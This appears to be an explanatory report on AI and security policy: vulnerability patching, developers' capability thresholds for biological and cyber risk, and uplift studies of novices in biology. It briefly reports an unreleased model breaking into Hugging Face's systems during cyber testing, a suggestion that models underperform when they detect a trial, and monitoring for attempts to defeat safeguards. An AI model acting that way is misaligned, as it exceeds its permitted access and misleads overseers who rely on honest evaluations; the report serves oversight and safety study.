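Defenders have the advantage of going first. A company can search its own code before it sells the product, with the full source code and the people who wrote it at hand, and it can fix flaws without anyone's permission. Anthropic reported that customers of its code-scanning tool used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers took more than five months to patch 629 of Glasswing's findings. The comparison is rough because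 the flaws were different, but Anthropic plausibly attributes the gap to companies fixing their own code. If this continues, programs should contain fewer flaws for attackers to find, and Anthropic expects software to end up much safer.

Attackers have an easier job in other ways. If a company updates 990 of its 1,000 computers, an attacker may need only one of the other ten. Attackers don't have to write a careful report, preserve compatibility with old programs or wait until a volunteer is available. They can also learn from published patches, which show where the flaws were. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, so keeping a report private protects users less than it used to.

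The volume of reports is also leading maintainers to give up some of the secrecy around unfixed flaws. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly instead of privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the maintainers were close to their limit and needed outside help. The choice is reasonable for minor flaws, but it lets attackers read about them before a fix exists.

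There is some evidence that attackers have not gained much from Glasswing's discoveries. VulnCheck found signs of real attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. But that count leaves out most of Anthropic's findings, which are still secret, and any flaws that attackers find with their own models and have no reason to announce.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on the kind of software. Defenders should gain where one company writes the code, fixes it and sends updates straight to users, as Mozilla does with Firefox. If nobody can fix a flaw or install the fix, attackers should gain.

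The clearest case is old equipment, such as a factory controller or a home router, which may run for many years after its manufacturer stops issuing updates. In terms of the earlier example, its repair rate is zero, so every flaw that anyone finds stays open until the owner replaces the equipment. Finding flaws faster helps the owner very little. Other owners could install an update but can't easily stop the machine to do it. Anthropic recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as secure default settings and detailed logs. An owner can also disconnect the equipment from the internet if it can work offline.

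Small open-source projects matter because large products are built from them. Thousands of programs may include a library that one person maintains in the evenings, and after that person fixes the library, each program's maker still has to adopt the fix. Górny (2026), who packages software for a Linux distribution, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that when maintainers give up, the people who depend on their code take on its repairs as well, until they too reach the limit of what one person can do.

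Curl has a security team and developers who sell support for it, which most projects lack, but its maintainers are still overloaded. Much of the available help is for projects like curl. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service for established projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. In August the company also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a project with one overworked maintainer still needs someone who knows the code well enough to decide whether to accept it.

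## Setting the capability level that blocks a release

Growing backlogs of software flaws and easier access to biological expertise are reasons for caution, but a developer needs a capability threshold to decide which model to hold back, preferably one it wrote before it had a finished model to sell. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI worry about much the same biological abilities but plan to respond very differently.

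### What a threshold has to specify

A usable threshold has to specify whose ability the model raises, what harm those people could then do, what tools they would otherwise have used, and how large the improvement is. It has to name the people because an explanation that greatly improves a novice's chances may be worthless to a virologist. No company could apply a promise never to release a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, because a good textbook also makes them slightly easier to build. The threshold also has to commit the developer to a response, since otherwise a model could cross it and nothing would change.

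The harm is the easiest part to define. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is about larger disasters, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For CB-2, Anthropic's benchmark is a weapon whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

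The choice of comparison tools can determine whether a model is ever blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices using only the internet complete a test task 10% of the time, and that each new model raises the success rate by eight percentage points over the one before. A company that blocks any model adding 20 points to the best tools already available, including earlier models, will never block one, even after five models have brought the rate to 50%. If the company always compares with the internet alone, it will block the third model, which brings the rate to 34%, 24 points above the internet-only rate.

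OpenAI avoids this problem in its High threshold for biology by comparing the model against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's CB-2 uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while CB-1 has no date. But each year, a baseline with a fixed date describes less accurately what an attacker could get elsewhere.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put a number on how much a model must improve people's abilities to reach its threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people, and OpenAI's High threshold if its assistance is "meaningful". Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests would show that a model has reached its threshold. Its first policy specified tests in advance, but Anthropic dropped that approach in October 2024 because it thought fixed tests might miss new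 dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted. It instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Such an argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a test score.

### The biological thresholds

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same situation, in which a model helps a person with basic technical training with a known kind of weapon. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. But OpenAI's threshold requires that the model enable the person to create the weapon, while Anthropic's requires that it help the person make or obtain the weapon and also deploy it. A model that helped someone make the weapon but not deploy it could therefore be High at OpenAI and below CB-1 at Anthropic.

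For its higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. To develop and use a novel weapon, such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it instead of the specialist.

OpenAI's Critical threshold looks easier to reach. A model meets it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, even if the expert could have hired someone to do the same. A model also meets it if it could produce a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved once connected to laboratory equipment.

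Anthropic has changed its definition more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A later version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms and policies. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced that wording with a test of whether a model can substitute for a specialist, and called the change a clarification.

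The new definition seems to have raised the threshold, only weeks before Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it. A model that doubled the speed of an expert team but couldn't replace a leading specialist would plausibly have met the old definition, but would not meet the new one. The new wording is easier to apply, because whether the team could have managed without the specialist is a clearer question than whether the model helped them.

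### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

The companies differ most in what they have promised to do. The table covers biology and, for OpenAI, cybersecurity as well.

| Threshold | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, red teaming and monitoring, at least as strong as its existing protections | Security controls against theft of the weights |
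| Anthropic, CB-2 | The same protections, covering more kinds of use; recommendations to policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats | No halt, and no security beyond the CB-1 level |
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Security controls; for cybersecurity, also protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
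| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards that meet a stricter standard | A halt until OpenAI has specified that standard; safeguards throughout development after that |

Under these rules, reaching CB-2 doesn't in itself block a release. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to meeting that standard, because of what competitors might do.

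GovAI thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but the rewrite leaves CB-2 much weaker than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic must extend its protections and explain, in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

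Risk Reports also have a gap during development. Anthropic must include a model it uses only internally if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research, but biological ability alone does not trigger this requirement.

Anthropic can still stop a release when no rule requires it to. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause did not change the thresholds. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page (2026) two days later.

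Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the biological level if its help to people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks would do the same. Before general release, an internal governance body has to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. During development, Google applies a recommended level of security to protect the weights from theft. A drawback of defining the levels by expected harm is that someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack as well as what the model can do.

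### Cybersecurity, with and without a threshold

OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity too. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats that a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

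Unlike most of the biological thresholds, neither cyber threshold mentions novices or experts. A model can carry out a software attack itself, so the user's skill matters much less.

OpenAI has to worry about a model before anyone outside the company can use it. In summer 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious user was involved, and a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in.

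*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. That objection still has force, because "sufficiently minimize" could mean that OpenAI is 80% or 99.9% sure its safeguards will hold.

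Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity. Besides CB-1 and CB-2, it covers the automation of research and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from that time, the 2024 version noted only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe may partly explain the omission, since a cyberattack could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which OpenAI would count as severe harm, without destabilising the world.

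Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because of its cyber abilities. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The card covers cybersecurity in a separate section.

This gives Anthropic freedom to react to a danger that its policy did not anticipate. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they cannot use the policy to work out which cyber result would block the next model. OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to follow, but it is not necessarily stricter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical.

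### OpenAI's rewrite of its framework

Astra was the first real test of the Critical threshold. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it did not include that standard. OpenAI had to write much of it while Astra was in training.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused only the internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it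 restarted on 28 August.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to change its Preparedness Framework. It wanted a broader approach that would connect its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* points out that most of the existing document dates to 2023, when Critical models were still hypothetical.

Some new rules took effect before the new text. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them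 to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that this level of rigour will be hard to reach. It was then still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

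So far, these changes have added duties around the thresholds but have not replaced the thresholds. In September, OpenAI applied the April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with Californian and European law, did not take over the Preparedness Framework's role. The important change is that OpenAI now has to make some safety decisions before a training run can continue, whereas it used to make most of them when a model was nearly ready for customers.

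### RAND's "if-then" scheme

Company frameworks leave out many of the biological design tools that scientists use, because universities and small firms build them too. On 8 December 2026, the research organisation RAND published a proposal for these tools, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. In it, Lee and five colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that governments can't respond to new hazards in near-real time. They therefore link particular capabilities to risk thresholds, and each threshold to a policy response. Policymakers can take some of these responses in advance.

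Some developers limit misuse of a biological tool by publishing a paper about it but withholding the code. Under a hypothetical rule for such tools, if a widely available coding agent could rebuild them from their papers, research funders would have to stop counting withheld code as a safeguard and have the papers themselves reviewed before publication. Testers can check this condition, and AISI and SecureBio have begun to do so. Funders could recruit reviewers in advance so that they would be ready when a model passed the test.

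If-then rules are attractive mainly because people agree on the response before they know whose tool will trigger it. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported such rules and wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. But a rule for biological tools also needs someone to enforce it, because a tool may come from any of hundreds of laboratories in different countries, whereas a company can hold back its own model.

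### Intermediate warning levels

CB-2 and Critical both describe the end of a long process, but in biology testers can examine only separate parts of that process, using harmless substitutes. This makes it easier to conclude that a model has not reached CB-2 than to show that it has. Someone needs evidence about every part to show that the model has reached it, while a developer can conclude that it has not by pointing to a single part where the model is weak or the evidence is uncertain. Even honest assessors could keep answering "not yet" while the model improved at every other part.

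Developers have sometimes added protections before a threshold required them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But this was voluntary, and a company under more commercial pressure could decide otherwise.

Developers could keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each warning level would concern one bottleneck and use results that a developer can collect, such as how long people take to do a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. Suppose novices with the tools of 2023 need 40 hours to plan a harmless laboratory project to an expert's satisfaction. A developer could promise to commission an outside trial if a model cut that time to 20 hours, and to limit detailed biology help to trusted users if a model cut it to 10. Partial evidence would then trigger a limited response, and a company that wanted to do nothing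 would have to explain why.

The idea has precedents. In 2024 Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but the safeguards would not be required immediately. Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier and easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for automated research, though it makes no such suggestion for biology. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its tests to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. OpenAI improvised something similar in August, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It concluded that the model was Critical almost four weeks later.

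A drawback of having more levels is that they leave more to dispute. Each level needs a definition, a test and a cut-off, and a company that dislikes a result can challenge any of them. If a model cuts the time for the planning task to 21 hours, someone will propose running the trial again. A company could also present a model as safe because it is two levels below the red line, even though nobody knows how far apart the levels are. In March 2025, Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its promise to define the tests for each next safety level in advance: capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels.

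Warning levels could also give false alarms. Novices might plan much faster with a model but still fail at the lab work, and restrictions would then burden legitimate scientists for little gain. After a few false alarms, staff might stop taking the levels seriously.

The objection is strongest against levels defined in words like "significant", because a vague level halfway to a vague threshold creates another dispute. It is weaker against numbers. Whether 21 hours is close enough to 20 is a narrow argument, and a company that loses it only has to run an extra trial or accept a temporary restriction. A harder problem is that companies write these levels and can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. A developer could address this by promising not to loosen a level while testing a model that might reach it.

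## Measuring whether a model helps people with biological tasks

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold depend on what a model enables people to do, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has reached either one. Nobody can ethically test the real task, so all the evidence is indirect. The quickest tests tend to be the least like real laboratory work.

### Four kinds of evidence

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and judge how useful that help would be. In a written-plan trial, people with and without a model write plans for a biological project, and experts grade the plans. In a laboratory trial, people with and without a model do harmless practical work, and researchers count how many in each group succeed.

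| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Whether the model knows the answer | Whether a person could use the answer | Slow to write, quick to rerun on each new model |
| Expert red teaming | How useful specialists find the model | What people would manage without it | Hours of specialists' time for each model |
| Written-plan trial | Whether people plan better with the model | Whether the plan would work | Days for participants, plus expert grading |
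| Laboratory trial | Whether people do practical work better | Dangerous work, and any model released too late to include | More than a year for the largest trial |

A benchmark can cost as much as a laboratory trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the largest laboratory trial at $1.9 million and that of one biology benchmark at $2.9 million. It estimates that a leading virology benchmark cost about $0.4 million. Time is a bigger problem than money, because the laboratory trial took four people over a year of full-time work, while a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

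### What question benchmarks can show

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. A model gets a question right only if it picks every true statement from a list and none of the false ones. With five statements, a random guess would be right once in 32 tries on average. This all-or-nothing marking helps explain why virologists average only about 22% on questions in their own field, even though they are allowed to look things up.

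By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of the virologists on the virology test. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with the company's biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on a test of molecular biology methods and 64.7% on a test about human pathogens, beating every expert who had taken any of the three. It scored 53.2% on a fourth test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

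A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer questions that any competent virologist could, it probably can't replace a virologist's advice, and for years developers used low scores to argue that their models were safe. A high score doesn't show that a model is unsafe, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. METR concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk, now that models outperform experts on most of them.

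### Expert judgement and written plans

Red teaming can find weaknesses that a fixed set of questions would miss. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model would save an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

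These ratings come from people imagining what someone else would gain, and they lack a comparison group. Several of the specialists found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be because they couldn't spot its mistakes there.

In a written-plan trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure.

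| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. However, Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and even the best protocol had two. Nobody produced a complete protocol with any of the models. The trial therefore found progress in planning but nobody who could have succeeded, since a plan with four fatal flaws still fails, as one with seven does. Reducing the number of flaws still matters because someone with fewer left to fix needs less help from an expert.

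The newer of the two older models, Opus 4.6, unexpectedly did worse than Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a model may underperform when it detects that it is in a trial. The lower result would then be a failure of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. There are also more ordinary explanations. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three, and with ten people in each group, a couple of weak participants could account for much of the gap.

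### The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to do molecular biology without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

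The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Beforehand, they all had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

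The researchers chose their main measure in advance, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are roughly consistent with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters, multiplying them by two and a half, or anything in between.

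The other results were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend that is not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it.

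The participants didn't find the models especially useful. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The model group lost confidence in the models as the weeks went on, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so low use doesn't obviously explain the result.

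Rodriguez and colleagues found a better explanation in the participants' notebooks. In one task, people had to choose materials on a computer before doing the practical work, and much of the failure came from bad choices, which a better model could have helped them avoid. By the original count, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so novices seemed to lack manual skill. But many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 started the practical work with a choice that could have succeeded. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with 21% by the original count. The true figure for practical skill may be lower than 41%, since the people who chose badly might also have been clumsier.

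The trial probably made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately. But its results may understate what models can do, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better than these participants did.

### Why small trials miss real effects

Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks, in which case roughly 75 people per group would have been enough. Far fewer did, and at the actual success rate they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

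A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. By convention, 1.96 is used to limit the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 to give an 80% chance of finding one that does. If a model raises success from 5% to 10%, the first part of the formula is 7.84, the part in square brackets is 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The study would then need about 430 people per group, or 860 in all, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited.

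The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is trying to detect, so small improvements require very large groups. A larger improvement, such as a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%, would need only about 140 people per group.

Suppose a trial has ten people per group and the model doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%. The average number of successes would be 0.5 without the model and 1 with it, and in about a fifth of such trials nobody in either group would succeed. For a statistically significant result, at least five people would have to succeed with the model and none without it. That would happen in about one in 1,000 trials, so the trial would almost always find "no significant difference".

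If nobody in a group of ten succeeds with the model, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Hong and colleagues list it among the earlier practical studies, none of which had more than ten participants. Such pilots can show whether the instructions make sense and how often people succeed, but they are too small for a company to cite as evidence that its model gives no uplift.

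### The computer-based study of novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published around the same time, seems to contradict the laboratory trial. Novices in the study answered difficult biology questions and did computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

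On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. On the test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, again above the experts. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and the novices with models scored 25.3%, so the novices were failing to use much of what the models could offer.

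The study had only 57 participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. All participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, the gains were large and consistent enough that the basic result is hard to dismiss.

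Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the strength of the models can't explain why the results differ. But the studies measured different things. Someone answering a written question is finished once they have the right answer, while in the laboratory that answer may only give them the next step to try. They then have to carry out that step properly, notice if it has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

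The people without models also had more ways to catch up in the laboratory, including eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of instructional videos. One result from the computer-based study supports this explanation. In its virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. A model seems to add much less when people already have a good source.

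Practical work can hide a large gain in knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices plan a project correctly 20% of the time without a model and 80% of the time with one, but only 10% of those with a good plan can carry it out. The share who finish the project rises from 2% to 8%. That is still a fourfold increase, but the gain is six percentage points instead of 60, and a trial would need about 200 people per group to detect it. This can't fully explain the laboratory trial's result, because the trial's interval excludes a fourfold increase in completion. The models probably also gave less help in that trial.

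*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The people a developer should worry about most may therefore be better at using a model than the participants in either study.

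### Why "five times" needs a starting rate

The figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success rather than the chance of success. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The confidence interval reported with the 4.16 is for an odds ratio, and the accuracy figures fit that reading. A 5% chance of success means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%, close to the reported accuracy.

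The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates are nearly equal when success is rare, but they can differ widely when it is common. If success rises from 50% to 80%, the odds quadruple, but people are only 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

Relative uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Absolute uplift is the first rate minus the second. Even when relative uplift is measured correctly, a value of five can correspond to very different absolute uplifts, as the table shows. The last column uses the same formula as before, which is only approximate for the smallest groups.

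| Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes per 1,000 people who try | People needed in each group to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4 | About 2,900 |
| 1% | 5% | 40 | About 280 |
| 5% | 25% | 200 | About 46 |
| 10% | 50% | 400 | About 17 |

If 30% of people already succeed without the model, the model can't raise the success rate fivefold. Ratios therefore tend to be largest on the hardest tasks, where almost nobody succeeds without help and one or two extra successes can greatly change the ratio.

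Absolute uplift is closer to what a developer needs to know, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. But even a small absolute uplift can be dangerous if each success could do great harm. Four extra successes per 1,000 attempts would be far too many if each could start an epidemic, and no affordable trial could detect an increase that small.

Uplift in a trial also doesn't translate directly into real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase is reasonable, because novices are only one possible source of outbreaks, and those who mastered the laboratory work would still face other obstacles.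 The doubling is a judgement, though, and nobody has the data to test it.

### The Threshold Exceedance Criteria

Uplift studies are hard to compare because researchers define novices, baselines and meaningful improvements differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules, called the Threshold Exceedance Criteria, for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, applied the rules to a frontier model before its release.

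For biology, the criteria require that participants have passed at least one relevant college course but have not completed a degree in the field. The criteria also specify which stages of an attack a written plan must cover, and they exclude scenarios with fewer than 100 intended casualties.

To meet the central criterion, "material uplift", the model must improve the plans on at least one measure by a statistically significant amount that is at least 10% of the measure's scale. The improvement must appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise a plan they wrote without it. Other criteria concern whether the model gives practical technical instructions, whether those instructions reach an expert's standard, and whether the plans seem likely enough to succeed compared with the record of real attempts. Under the framework, a model counts as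 providing uplift overall only if it meets all the criteria.

The study had 527 participants, divided among the four kinds of weapon. Some planned with only the internet, some with the model, and the rest planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

| Kind of weapon | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
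|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model exceeded the study's 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction in all four areas, but it gave material uplift in only one. More than two thirds of the chemical plans contained expert-level instruction, yet they did not improve enough on plans written by similar people using the internet to count as material uplift. A tester who looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that the model was more dangerous. Amazon's team added safeguards for radiological weapons before the model's wider release, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

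The biological result is reassuring, but the criteria make material uplift hard to find. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little for existing ones would not meet them. The 10% rule also measures absolute uplift, so a rise from 1% to 5% in the estimated chance of success would not count, though it is a fivefold increase. For the biological plans, the experts' lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6% with the model's help. The improvement on that measure could not have reached ten percentage points even if the estimate without the model had been zero.

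These percentages are also only experts' estimates, because nobody can test the plans by carrying them out. The framework's main advantage is that it sets the rules before the results are known. A critic who thinks ten points is too many can propose five, instead of arguing about what "significant help" means.

### Models since the 2025 trial

The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and newer models score much higher on biology tests. In the computer-based study, models working alone averaged 41% on the test about human pathogens. Less than a year after the laboratory trial ended, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. On the virology test, Anthropic measured 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models did worse than 2026 models on badly written questions of the kind a novice is likely to ask. They think a new trial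 could find greater uplift.

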